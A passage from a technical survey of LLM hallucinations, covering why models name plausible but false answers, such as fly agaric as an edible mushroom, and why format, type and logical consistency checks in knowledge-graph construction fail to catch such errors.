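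Training a model to refuse had the same problem. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA on 1,000 unassociated hallucinations, replacing each false answer with a refusal, and on 1,000 correct answers left unchanged. It then refused 82 per cent of new questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations, but only 28 per cent of those that had led to associated ones. It also refused 29.5 per cent of the questions it had previously answered correctly, so it did not separate associated hallucinations from correct answers. When trained on associated hallucinations instead, it still refused only 33 per cent of new questions of that kind.

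These results come from two models of 7 and 8 billion weights and four types of question. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, found a similar pattern in small models trained on invented biographies. In these biographies, a person's surname determined an attribute, such as birth city, with probability ρ and was otherwise unrelated to it. Detectors that worked when ρ was 0 did much worse when it was 0.9. Increasing the models' size from 100 million to 1 billion weights did not restore their ability to recall facts or to decline questions about unknown people.

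A simplified case from their mathematical analysis shows why confidence fails as a warning. Suppose an attribute has two values, +1 and −1, and people with a certain surname have +1 in 99 cases out of 100. The best prediction for a new person with that surname is

0.99 × (+1) + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98,

which is close to certain, although the model has never met the person. A check that flags only low-confidence answers will pass this one, including in the one case in a hundred where it is false. A model could avoid the problem by memorising every person separately and learning nothing from surnames, but then it would hardly generalise at all.

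Wang and colleagues also tested larger models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They estimated the strength of each association by the overlap between the Wikipedia articles that mention the entities in the question and those that mention the entities in the answer. When the overlap was greater, the models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, reported higher confidence and repeated the same answer more often. For two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, most detectors were barely better than chance on the group of questions with the most overlap. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the effect was not confined to the two small models in the Wikidata study.

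A different kind of detector, described in *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026), does better. It finds the keyword in a question that most affects the model's preference between two candidate answers, removes it, and has the model answer again. In one example, the model must choose whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart is the musician who was with Warner Bros. Records but not with the All-Stars. It picks Clapton, who did play with the All-Stars, perhaps because it associates Clapton more strongly with the label. Removing a misleading keyword often leads the model to the right answer, whereas removing a useful one tends to leave it with no clear preference.

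This method reached an AUROC of 0.910 on questions about scientists where the model had demonstrably learned the relevant facts, so errors from strong associations are detectable in principle. But the method needs two candidate answers to compare, and nobody seems to have tried it on the associated hallucinations from the Wikidata study.

### The right kind of answer without an association

Unassociated hallucinations can be on-topic too. Cheang and colleagues give the example of a model that has no information about Brenda Johnston and gives "Portland" as her birthplace. They class this answer as unassociated and describe such output as detached from the input, but it is detached only from her name. The sentence needs a city and Portland is a city, so the answer is on-topic, and it is plausible to anyone who doesn't know Johnston.

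*Summing Up the Facts* (2024), a study of the attention units that take part in recall, offers an explanation for such guesses. Some of these units respond mainly to the relation and hardly at all to the subject. They raise the probability of many answers of the right kind at once, so "was born in the city of" makes city names more likely whoever the sentence is about. Preliminary results suggest that such units depend more on the subject in larger models.

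Data on basketball players suggest that models giving a false birthplace tend to name a few well-known cities. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, asked GPT-3.5 and other models where players were born. GPT-3.5 named only about 13 different cities per 100 wrong answers. The median wrong answer had Wikipedia pages in 186 languages, compared with 75 for the median true birthplace. Portland as the birthplace of an unknown person fits this pattern, since it is a familiar name in the right category.

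An association can also lead a model off topic. In the concept hierarchies of Funk and colleagues, the drift from trees to apple to iPad looks like the result of a strong association, although nobody measured this. Whether an answer relies on the subject is therefore separate from whether it fits the request. Most of the false answers in the Wikidata study were unassociated, meaning that they didn't rely on the subject, but they were presumably still names or dates, as the questions required. The detectors caught many of these on-topic false outputs and mainly missed those about subjects that the model had learned a lot about.

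### When frequent facts override rarer ones

Obama's birthplace is a case of one strong association overriding another. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this competition under controlled conditions in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*. In their main example, a request for a "famous singer in North Korea" produces Kim Jong Un. The country's name is so closely tied to its leader that the word "singer" has little effect, which they call "overshadowing".

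They trained models from scratch on artificial data made of random tokens, so no false statements in the data could explain the errors. Pairs of statements shared most of their wording but had different endings, and one ending was more frequent than the other by a factor P, which ranged from 2 to 100. To measure overshadowing, the researchers divided the rate at which the model gave the frequent ending where the rare one belonged by the rate at which it gave the frequent ending correctly. The result, R, followed the rule

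R(P) = α log(P / P₀),

where α and P₀ are constants fitted to the data. Each multiplication of P adds the same amount to R, so a rise from 2 to 10 matters as much as a rise from 10 to 50. R also grew when the distinguishing words made up a smaller part of the sentence, and when the model was larger. The rule can only hold over a limited range, since a rate cannot rise forever. Nor does it follow that today's much larger models make more such errors, because their training differs in many other ways.

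One of their tests on ordinary text closely resembles the mushroom case. They asked OLMo, an open model with public training data, for outstanding female AI scientists, and its list included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. Both are AI scientists, but they are men. The more common association between AI scientists and men had overridden the word "female" in the request.

Tong and colleagues provide better evidence that frequency causes such shifts. They invented 50 pairs of people who shared several facts, then trained three existing models further, varying how often one shared fact appeared with one person rather than the other. As the imbalance grew from none to its maximum, the models' preference for the more frequently paired person increased. The size of the effect varied greatly between models, with the measured difference rising from 0.013 to 0.564 for Ministral-3 but only from 0.002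 to 0.064 for Llama-3.2.

Tong and colleagues found strong associations behind correct answers about as often as behind false ones. A model answers wrongly when an association that favours the wrong answer influences it more than the rest of the question does.

Outside controlled experiments, the evidence is only correlational. Ni and colleagues report that between 40 and 70 per cent of GPT-3.5's wrong answers, depending on the subject area, were better known than the right ones. This tendency towards better-known answers is much clearer for birthplaces than for film directors. When GPT-3.5 named the wrong director, the median wrong name had Wikipedia pages in only 5 languages, compared with 21 for the true director, so fame alone doesn't explain those errors.

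### Why training and grading reward a guess

Associations help explain which wrong answer a model gives, but not why it answers instead of saying "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer a two-part statistical explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

Some false outputs originate in the initial training on text. Certain facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can only learn them one by one. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the share of false outputs after this training is at least roughly the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, even if every statement in the data is true. The result extends a theorem that two of them published in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*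 (2023). A model is "calibrated" if its probabilities match how often things occur, which is the goal of this stage of training. The bound does not apply to a model that abstains whenever it is uncertain, but such a model would predict ordinary text badly.

The other part comes afterwards, when developers refine a model and compare it with others on standard tests. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

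Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both answer 60 correctly. On the remaining 40, one model answers "I don't know", while the other gives its best guess and is right a quarter of the time.

| | Cautious model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 70 |
| False answers | 0 | 30 |
| "I don't know" | 40 | 0 |
| Score with no penalty | 60 | 70 |
| Score with 3 points off per false answer | 60 | −20 |

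Under the usual rule the guessing model wins, with 30 false answers that cost it nothing. The authors propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a false answer. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The last row of the table uses t = 0.75, so the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The paper prints 2 for this threshold, which looks like a slip.) A guess with a one-in-four chance then has an expected score of 0.25 − 0.75 × 3 = −2, and it is better to abstain.

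The arithmetic is correct, and it shows that the usual scoring favours guessing. It is unclear how much of the false output of real models comes from this, because the paper does not compare models trained under the two scoring rules, and a developer can reward caution in training even if public tests do not.

### The fly agaric as a likely continuation

Of these explanations, overshadowing fits the fly agaric error best. The fly agaric is one of the most famous mushrooms, so text about mushrooms mentions it often, and its name is a likely continuation of almost any list of them. Only the word "edible" distinguishes a request for edible mushrooms from a request for any mushrooms. If that word has too little influence, the model continues as though it were absent, just as OLMo continued a list of AI scientists.

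The argument about facts that appear only once fits this case poorly, because the fly agaric's toxicity is widely documented and Gemma stated it correctly when asked separately. The argument about grading may explain a little of the error. KGFiller prompts the model for names and does not reward it for leaving any out, which does not discourage a model that tends to guess from adding species it is less sure of.

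All of this is a hypothesis that nobody seems to have tested for the Gemma case. The method of Cheang and colleagues would need adapting, because it blocks the name of a person in the question, and a request for edible mushrooms doesn't name a species. A simpler test would compare the probability Gemma gives to "*Amanita muscaria*" when the request is for edible mushrooms, for poisonous mushrooms and for mushrooms in general. If overshadowing is responsible, changing the adjective should make little difference. If the probability drops sharply without "edible", the model has probably linked the species with edibility, perhaps from texts that describe how to boil it. Anyone can download Gemma's weights, so the experiment would need few resources.

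## Why checks of format, type and consistency let the entry through

A program can test a model's answers before it stores them. The usual tests are fast and take little computation because they don't rely on any knowledge of mushrooms, which is also why the fly agaric entry passes them.

### Two meanings of "semantically valid"

Ciatto and colleagues explain that KGFiller could not recognise Mistral's "chemotherapy infusion" as a wrong entry among the drinks, because it is grammatical and "semantically valid". That phrase can mean that an entry makes sense and is of the right kind or, more strongly, that it is true. Sousa and Paulheim (2025) use something like the weaker sense in *Improving Knowledge Graph Embeddings through Contrastive Learning with Negative Statements*. They object that swapping random entries into true triples can produce false ones that are semantically invalid and therefore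 trivial to recognise. "Mozart, occupation, Germany" would be an example, since Germany is not an occupation. "Mozart, occupation, playwright" is valid in this sense, but false.

The chemotherapy infusion only half meets the weaker sense, because it is meaningful but does not belong among drinks. KGFiller's filter tests neither condition, so even an invented word like "flimbish" would pass. The filter finds the longest stretch of the reply that is formatted as a list, with names separated by commas, semicolons, "and" or "or", or set out on bulleted or numbered lines. It accepts any run of words as a name, and any run of letters, digits and punctuation as a word. It also discards phrases typical of refusals, such as "I'm sorry".

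Both the chemotherapy infusion and the fly agaric passed this filter, so it does not separate off-topic errors from on-topic ones. The chemotherapy infusion is easier for a reader or a later check to find. Several simple checks would remove it, but stopping the fly agaric requires information about toxicity.

### Checks on the form of the output

A format check tests whether an output follows a required syntax. KGFiller's list grammar is a loose one. A stricter one uses JSON, a common text format in which every value has a label, together with a JSON Schema, which specifies the labels a record must have and the type of value that goes with each. A record for the mushroom could look like this:

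{"name": "Amanita muscaria", "class": "edible mushroom"}

A schema might require both labels, require the name to be text, and limit the class to the ontology's 54 class names. The record meets all these conditions, as would a record that puts "chemotherapy infusion" in the class of infusions.

In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared each value in the reply with a reference answer. GPT-5.4, which led their overall ranking, followed the schema in 99.3 per cent of cases, but it gave the correct value in 79.8 per cent of the fields and got the entire record right in 46.9 per cent of cases. In a typical error, a model listed someone's occupation as "American country music artist" where the source supported only "country music artist". Some of these errors are harmless, because the scoring is strict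 and counts "United States" as wrong when the reference is "American". The models were also given a text that contained the answer, whereas Gemma was not.

Many systems go further and make it impossible for the model to break the format. At each step of the reply, the software sets the probability of every token that would violate the schema to zero and rescales the rest. If A is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability of an allowed token w is

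P′(w) = P(w) / Σ P(v), with the sum over all v in A.

For two allowed tokens w and v, the ratio P′(w)/P′(v) equals P(w)/P(v). So a schema that accepts any text as a name doesn't change the relative probability of "Amanita" and "porcini" at the point where the model chooses between them.

Format constraints can make the content worse. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) gave three small models (0.5 to 1.7 billion weights) 1,000 short problems each in arithmetic, logic and similar tasks. The prompt requested JSON in one condition, and the software enforced it in the other.

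| | Format requested | Format enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Output follows the schema | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Answer is right, whatever the format | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Output follows the schema and the answer is right | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Output follows the schema and the answer is wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

Enforcing the schema hardly changed the number of usable right answers. It mainly turned malformed outputs into well-formed wrong ones. Even without enforcement, passing the check was a poor sign of a right answer. Of the outputs that followed the schema, 19.5 per cent (12.0/61.5) were right, about the same as the 19.7 per cent among all outputs. This varied by task, with well-formed outputs right more often than the rest in the logic problems but less often in arithmetic.

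In a separate test with 200 calendar requests, every output was well formed whether or not the software enforced the format, but enforcement reduced the share of correct bookings from 91.5 to 48.0 per cent. Nearly all the failures were wrong durations. One request for a 30-minute meeting produced a valid booking for 180 minutes, which a calendar program would accept. These losses may not carry over to large models, and one of the three small models became more accurate under the constraint. Ray recommends letting a model solve the problem first and then putting the answer into the required format. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026) compares six such systems and advises developers to report validity and correctness separately.

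### Checks on the name and its type

Another check looks the name up in a register of species, which lists accepted scientific names and their biological classification. *Amanita muscaria* is listed as a fungus, so the entry passes. The lookup would reject a species that the model had invented, and a similar list of known foods and drinks would reject the chemotherapy infusion. But the register doesn't record whether a species is edible.

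A type check tests whether an entry is the right kind of thing for its place. The fly agaric passes because it is a mushroom, and the chemotherapy infusion should fail because it is a medical treatment. The check works only if the type information comes from a source other than the entry itself. In KGFiller's ontology, the only record of what the chemotherapy infusion is comes from the class the program put it in. A check that relied on that record would accept the entry because it is already classed as an infusion.

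Type rules for relations, such as the skeleton's requirement that an ingredient be edible, have a similar weakness. In OWL, the standard language for ontologies, programs use such a rule to infer facts, not to reject entries. If someone records the fly agaric, an inedible mushroom, as an ingredient of a risotto, a program that applies the rule will infer that the mushroom is edible.

Some methods learn from the data which combinations of types are normal. *Type Information-Assisted Self-Supervised Knowledge Graph Denoising* (2025) builds on the observation that correct triples use only a small fraction of the possible combinations. It compresses the stored triples into a smaller set, reconstructs the full set from that, and treats the triples it fails to reproduce as suspect. This approach has a good chance of catching a medical treatment listed among drinks, because that combination is unusual,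 but it is unlikely to catch a false entry that puts a mushroom in a class of mushrooms.

SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, is a web standard for stating conditions that stored data must meet. A condition might be that every edible mushroom has exactly one scientific name and at least one source. Unlike a rule in OWL, this condition fails an entry that has no source, which can force somebody to look for evidence. But it checks only that a source is present, so any link satisfies it, even one to a page that describes the fly agaric as poisonous. Entries for porcini and the fly agaric both fail if they have no source.

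### Consistency and truth

A consistency check tests whether an entry contradicts anything already stored. For ontologies, a program called a reasoner does this using description logic, a formal language for statements about classes, instances and relations. The entry and one of the skeleton's rules look like this:

amanita_muscaria : EdibleMushroom (the fly agaric is an edible mushroom)

EdibleMushroom ⊑ Edible (every edible mushroom is an edible thing)

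To define consistency, logicians use interpretations, each of which describes one possible world. An interpretation I consists of a set of things. It assigns one of these things to every instance and a subset of them to every class. "a : C" holds in that world if I(a) is a member of I(C), and "C ⊑ D" holds if I(C) is contained in I(D). Then:

- A set of statements is consistent if all of them hold in at least one possible world.
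- A set of statements is true if all of them hold in the actual world.

True statements are always consistent with each other, but false statements can be consistent too. The reasoner only checks for contradictions, so it accepts an entry that describes the poisonous fly agaric as a harmless mushroom.

The check is even weaker for a skeleton like the one in the food experiment, because it cannot fail. In a world that contains a single thing, every name can refer to that thing (OWL allows several names for one thing), and the thing can belong to every class and be an ingredient of itself. All statements of the form "a is a C", "every C is a D" and "a is an ingredient of b" hold in this world. So the ontology is consistent whatever the model adds to it, unless it contains a rule that excludes something. Ciatto and colleagues mention no such rule in their skeleton, so a reasoner would accept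 "meat" as an instance of meat, as well as the entries for the fly agaric and the chemotherapy infusion.

A comparison of KGFiller with 16 earlier methods lists it as the only one that keeps the result consistent. Here, "consistent" means only that the result still conforms to the skeleton, which it can do even if every entry is false.

### Adding a rule and a fact

An obvious remedy is to add a rule that nothing is both edible and poisonous:

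Edible ⊓ Poisonous ⊑ ⊥

Here ⊓ stands for the overlap of two classes and ⊥ for the empty class. The entry still passes because the ontology doesn't state that the fly agaric is poisonous, and a reasoner works under the open-world assumption, which treats a missing statement as unknown. The rule even adds an error, since the fly agaric is listed as edible and nothing edible is poisonous, so the reasoner now derives that the fly agaric is not poisonous.

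Under the closed-world assumption, a program treats every statement it cannot derive as false. It cannot derive "the fly agaric is poisonous", so it would conclude that the mushroom is not poisonous and still accept the entry. A program could instead reject any new entry the knowledge base does not already support, but it would then reject porcini as well. *Bridging Structure and Semantics* (2026), a study of how to verify triples, notes that a statement is not false merely because it is absent from a knowledge graph.

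If someone adds the fact that the fly agaric is poisonous, the reasoner reports a contradiction, because the entry, the rule and the new fact cannot all be true. Software can also list the three conflicting statements, but deleting any one of them restores consistency.

| Statement deleted | What the ontology then states |
|---|---|
| The fly agaric is edible | It is poisonous |
| The fly agaric is poisonous | It is edible |
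| Nothing is both edible and poisonous | It is both |

No row is logically preferable to another. Even the last could be right, because if "edible" covers food that is safe only after boiling, the rule is the mistake. A program could follow a policy such as deleting the newest statement, but the result would then depend on the order of entry, and the program would delete the warning if the model's answer was in the ontology first. Leaving the contradiction in place doesn't work either, because in standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction, including that porcini is poisonous.

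The new fact draws attention to an entry that had passed every earlier check. It can do this because it contains information about the mushroom's toxicity, which someone had to get from outside the ontology.

### Why a true entry and a false one get the same verdict

Caesar's mushroom (*Amanita caesarea*), a close relative of the fly agaric, is a delicacy in Italy. The table compares how the checks treat the two mushrooms and the chemotherapy infusion.

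| Check | Caesar's mushroom (true) | Fly agaric (false, on-topic) | Chemotherapy infusion (false, off-topic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| List grammar and refusal filter | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| JSON Schema, or output constrained to it | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Register of species or foods | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Type check with independent types | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| SHACL condition that requires a source | Passes if it has one | Passes if it has one | Passes if it has one |
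| Reasoner, with or without the rule on poison | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The two mushrooms get the same result in every row, and the reason is a short argument.

1. The verdict of a check depends only on certain features of an entry, such as its syntax, its type or its conflicts with stored statements.
2. A true entry and a false one can have all of these features in common.
3. The check therefore accepts both or rejects both.

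The conclusion follows from the premises, so only the premises can be doubted. The first is true of any fixed procedure if "features" includes everything the procedure uses. The second holds for the checks in the table, but not for one that looks up each species in a reliable guide to edibility, because the two mushrooms differ in edibility. The argument therefore allows for automatic checks that catch the fly agaric, but only if they use some feature that varies with the truth.

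The same point applies to checks that are only partly informative. By Bayes' rule, passing a check changes the odds that an entry is true as follows:

odds after passing = odds before × Pr(pass | true) / Pr(pass | false).

If true and false entries pass equally often, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. A type check raises the odds by removing off-topic entries, all of which are false, but it doesn't change the odds among on-topic entries.

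### Whether plausibility scores can tell them apart

The second premise looks weaker for statistical methods, which draw on everything in a knowledge base at once. The usual ones represent each subject, relation and object as a vector and calculate a score for every triple. In TransE, an early and simple example, the score of a triple with vectors h, r and t is

score = −‖h + r − t‖,

so a triple scores highly when adding the relation's vector to the subject's leads close to the object's. Training adjusts the vectors until stored triples score higher than altered ones. A mushroom's vector then reflects all of its links, and a poisonous species might end up in a different region from the edible ones although both have the same type.

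Shirvani-Mahdavi, Akrami and Li (2025), in *On Large-Scale Evaluation of Embedding Models for Knowledge Graph Completion*, tested this with four such methods on data from Freebase, a large public knowledge graph. They paired true triples with false ones made by replacing the subject or object. The methods classified 77 to 95 per cent of the triples correctly when the replacement was of a different type, but only 54 to 62 per cent when it was of the same type. Guessing would give about 50 per cent. The researchers conclude that the methods mainly learn which types go together.

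Two features of the test make the second result look worse than it is. "False" here means absent from the dataset, so some of the triples counted as false may be true. The researchers also chose as each replacement the same-type candidate that the method itself ranked highest, so every method was tested on the errors that were hardest for it to detect. This selection is fairly realistic for on-topic false outputs, though, because a language model also tends to name the candidates to which it assigns the highest probability.

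In *Knowledge Graph Error Detection with Contrastive Confidence Adaption*, Liu, Liu and Hu (2023) compared three kinds of error. They added false triples to two datasets, so that 5 per cent of each was false, and had detectors rank all the triples by how suspicious they looked. The figures below show what share of the 5 per cent ranked most suspicious were real errors, and picking at random would score about 0.05. "Similar" errors use a replacement that resembles the original in meaning and occurs elsewhere with the same relation. "Adversarial" errors are wrong predictions by TransE.

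| Dataset | Detector | Random errors | Similar errors | Adversarial errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freebase extract | TransE | 0.726 | 0.304 | 0.125 |
| Freebase extract | CCA | 0.768 | 0.453 | 0.240 |
| WordNet extract | TransE | 0.434 | 0.351 | 0.314 |
| WordNet extract | CCA | 0.807 | 0.657 | 0.545 |

WordNet is a database of English words and the relations between their meanings. The scores fall as the errors become more plausible, but they stay well above chance. The objection is therefore partly right, because plausibility scores contain some information about truth beyond the type. Liu and colleagues' detector, CCA, also uses written descriptions of the subject and object. On both datasets, removing the part that processes these descriptions hurt its performance more than removing any other part. A description can contain evidence about the fact in question. For example, Liu and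 colleagues cite an error in the Freebase data that lists the comedian George Lopez as a disc jockey, which a sentence about his career would help to expose.

In *Schema-Aware Planning with Hybrid Knowledge Toolset for Knowledge Graph Triple Verification*, Ma, Ou and colleagues (2026) built a program in which a language model plans how to investigate each triple, searches the knowledge graph, Wikipedia and the web, and gives a verdict. On test sets in which half the triples had been made false by a replacement of the right type, its verdicts were correct for 87.1 per cent of triples from Freebase and 93.6 per cent from Wikidata. This program is a truth check, because it tests each triple against evidence about the world rather than scoring how well it fits the rest of the graph.

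A plausibility score would probably do little to flag the false entry in KGFiller's ontology that lists fly agaric (*Amanita muscaria*) as an edible mushroom. The same language model produced all the links in the ontology, and none concerns toxins. The vector for fly agaric could therefore reflect only its place in the edible class and any recipes the model had attached to it, and both would make the false entry look more plausible.

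### Learning to detect errors from true statements alone

A detector might instead learn from a large collection of true statements and flag whatever does not fit. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, prove a theorem about when this can work.

In their model, a possible world is a set of true statements, which they call a "language" after older work in learning theory. The actual world, K, is one of a known list of candidates L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on. The detector receives the true statements of K one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, and each of them eventually appears. It can also check whether a given statement belongs to a given candidate world or to G, the set of everything the language model outputs. After each statement it receives, the detector outputs an answer to whether G contains anything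 outside K. It succeeds if, after finitely many statements, its answers are correct and stay correct.

According to the theorem, a detector that always succeeds exists for a list of candidate worlds if and only if some method can identify the actual world, K, from the same examples. One direction is simple to prove. Once a method has identified K, the detector goes through all possible statements in turn, looking for one that is in G but not in K.

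For the other direction, Karbasi and colleagues turn a detector into a method of identification. The examples eventually rule out every candidate world that lacks one of the true statements, but not those that contain all the true statements and some false ones. The method therefore runs the detector on each remaining candidate as though it were a language model's output. The detector eventually flags the candidates that contain false statements, and the method selects the first one that passes both tests.

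For many lists of possible worlds, it is impossible to identify the actual world from true examples. Suppose the mushroom species in an endless catalogue are numbered. In one possible world all of them are edible, and in each of the others only the first n are, for some number n. A language model calls every species edible, and a detector has to judge whether the model is truthful from examples stating that species 1 is edible, then species 2, and so on. If the detector never declares the model truthful, it fails in the world where all species are edible. If it does so after species n, the examples may only repeat the first n from then on, because no others are edible, and it has to withdraw its verdict. Species n + 1 may then appear. Some orders of examples can therefore make the detector switch verdicts forever. The same difficulty arises under the open-world assumption, since a missing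 statement may be false or may just not have appeared yet.

The paper uses a different example, in which the true statements are the multiples of some number, and states that no detector exists for it. This looks like a mistake. The smallest multiple of a positive whole number is the number itself, so a detector that picks the smallest number it has seen will eventually identify the right world. The theorem still holds, but the example shows that whether detection is impossible depends on which worlds are on the list.

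Labelled false examples change the result. Suppose that every possible statement eventually appears with a label, true or false. The detector then only has to wait for a statement that is labelled false and belongs to G. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this works for every list of worlds. The method just looks up the answer, so it doesn't generalise from "the fly agaric is not edible" to the death cap, which needs its own label. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many false examples a practical detector would need, and whether the result survives when some labels are wrong.

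The model is highly idealised:

- Every statement is clearly true or clearly false, which does not hold for "edible" without further specification.
- The examples contain no errors.
- The language model receives no prompts and has a fixed set of outputs.
- The detector has unlimited computing power and time, and nothing tells it when its verdict has become final.
- The verdict concerns the language model as a whole and does not identify which of its outputs are false.

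Karbasi and colleagues argue that most of these simplifications make detection easier, so if detection is impossible under them, it is probably even harder in practice. That is reasonable for clean data and unlimited computing, but less convincing for the list of worlds, because the real world may have regularities that rule out the troublesome candidates, as with the multiples. A practical detector can also be useful without being right in every case.

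The last simplification matters most for a single stored entry. The impossibility proof needs a language model with infinitely many outputs. For one statement, a rule that uses only true examples and treats the statement as false until it appears among them succeeds in the limit, because a true statement will eventually appear and a false one never will. This is the closed-world assumption again. It would keep the fly agaric out of the class of edible mushrooms, but it would also exclude every edible species until the examples included it, which could take an unknown length of time.

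## Whether the model can catch its own error

Gemma listed the fly agaric as an edible mushroom, but when Ciatto and colleagues asked about the species in a separate query, it answered that the mushroom is poisonous. Asking the same model one more question would have exposed the error without a field guide or a mycologist.

How often a model can catch its own error depends on the *generation-verification gap*, the difference between how well it answers a question and how well it judges a proposed answer. Judging is plausibly easier because the question already contains the answer to be checked. A model asked to name edible mushrooms must choose among thousands of possible names, and a famous name has an advantage whether or not it is right. If the model is asked whether the fly agaric is edible, it only has to choose between yes and no, and whatever it associates with that species, including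 its toxicity, can influence the choice.

### Agreement between answers and judgements

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, and "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, measured how often models contradict themselves like this. For factual questions, they had the model write one correct and one misleading answer, then showed it both in random order and asked which was correct. If they had only asked whether its last answer was correct, a model that always said yes would have got a perfect score. GPT-4 chose the answer it had offered as correct in 95 per cent of cases. Its average consistency across five kinds of task was 76 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

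This score measures only whether the model's answers agree with each other, so false answers can still score well. A model trained on the popular belief that Edison invented the light bulb can give that as the correct answer, choose it again later and count as consistent.

*RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared models' ability to generate answers with their ability to judge them, over whole sets of possible answers. Gemma-2-2B's most likely next word for "Olives are a kind of" was "fruit", but it answered no to "Do you think olives are fruit?" Olives are fruit, so a self-check would have deleted a true entry.

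They also trained the model so that its yes-or-no judgements ranked answers in the same order as its completions did. On a task about categories, the correlation between the two rose from 0.76 to 0.94, but the AUROC of the judgements (the chance that a true answer outranks a false one) fell from 0.970 to 0.935. More agreement therefore does not always make errors easier to find, and a judge that always agreed with the generator would find none.

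### Famous names and correct names

A later study, *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested a query close to KGFiller's own. It used the sentence "An example of a X is a" for ten categories, such as furniture, with a balanced list of right and wrong completions. The study recorded the probability the model gave to each completion, and to answering "yes" when asked whether the thing belonged to the category. For Gemma-2-9B, a later relative of KGFiller's Gemma, the probability of "yes" separated right from wrong completions with an AUROC of 0.949, compared with 0.669 for the probability of the completion.

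Part of the difference has nothing to do with knowledge. Helium and oganesson are both correct examples of a noble gas, but a model will name helium far more often because people write about it far more often. The paper derives a correction for this. Let p be the probability that the model gives to an answer being correct. Suppose that, when asked for a correct example, the model gives the answer only if it counts it as correct, and then with average probability a. When asked for an *incorrect* example, it gives the answer only if it counts it as incorrect, with average probability b. The probabilities of the answer under the two requests are then

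G = p × a and W = (1 − p) × b,

and dividing one by the other gives

p / (1 − p) = (G / W) × (b / a).

If a model favours a famous name equally as a right and as a wrong example, b/a is about 1 and G/W gives the odds that the answer is correct. Suppose that a model asked for an edible mushroom names the fly agaric with probability 5 per cent and porcini with probability 4 per cent. When asked for an inedible one, it names the fly agaric with probability 20 per cent and porcini with probability 0.5 per cent. The fly agaric is the more likely answer to the first request, but its odds of being edible are 5/20, or one to four, while those of porcini are 4/0.5, or eight to one.

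On the category task, this correction raised the AUROC of the completions from 0.669 to 0.812, still well below 0.949. The derivation describes an ideally rational speaker, which a language model is not, and nobody can measure b/a directly. GPT-5 also wrote many of the wrong completions as deliberate mistakes, which may be easier to reject than the unintended errors in a model's own answers.

### Knowing the answer or guessing

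Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tested larger models on facts that receive very different amounts of coverage: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers, all from 2002 to 2024. For each fact they asked one open question and two judgement questions, which required the model to accept the true value and reject an altered one. GPT 5.4 answered 45 per cent of the open questions and 73 per cent of the judgement questions correctly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 65 and 83 per cent correctly. Newer models have since replaced both.

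Those gaps of 28 and 18 points look large, but guessing could account for nearly all of them. Someone who tosses a coin gets half of the judgements right and almost none of the lottery numbers. A model that knew 45 per cent of the facts and tossed a coin for the rest would make

0.45 + 0.55 × ½ = 0.725

of the judgements correctly, and one that knew 65 per cent would reach 0.825. The measured values are almost the same. Davidson and colleagues define a score that corrects for guessing, but the gaps they tabulate leave the correction out. The averages are therefore poor evidence that a model can recognise facts it cannot produce.

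Better evidence comes from basketball games played around 2013. GPT 5.4 gave the right score for half of them. When judging scores it was shown, it accepted 80 per cent of the true ones and rejected 88 per cent of the altered ones, an average of 84 per cent. It would have averaged 75 per cent if it had known half the scores and guessed the rest.

An experiment with invented facts suggests when a model can confirm a fact that it cannot produce. The researchers made up 150 facts, for instance that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it, and with enough training they could usually do both. When training continued on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to confirm them declined more slowly.

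A gap of this kind therefore belongs mainly to facts that a model has met often enough to recognise but not to recall, or has partly lost. With very little exposure, as for old lottery numbers, judging is no use either. With a great deal, both abilities work, which is how Davidson and colleagues explain an earlier study that found no gap on ordinary factual questions. (Another found models generating better than they judged, though on other kinds of task.)

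Too little exposure probably didn't cause Gemma's first answer. If overshadowing caused it, asking about the species itself helps because the mushroom's fame no longer competes with the word "edible".

### When a model says yes too easily

A self-check also fails if the model tends to agree with whatever it is shown. GPT 5.4 accepted 82 per cent of the true statements but rejected only 64 per cent of the false ones. Making it reason for longer before answering did not help. At the medium reasoning setting, it accepted 90 per cent of the true statements and rejected 61 per cent of the false ones. At the same setting, the smaller GPT 5.4 mini rejected only 43 per cent of the false statements, fewer than random guessing would. Gemini 3.1 Pro did not show this bias towards agreeing.

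Some of the models declined to answer open questions they were likely to get wrong, but none declined to judge a statement. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had to judge a set of lottery numbers from 2002, it reasoned in one reply that statements in prompts of this kind are usually accurate, so it accepted the numbers.

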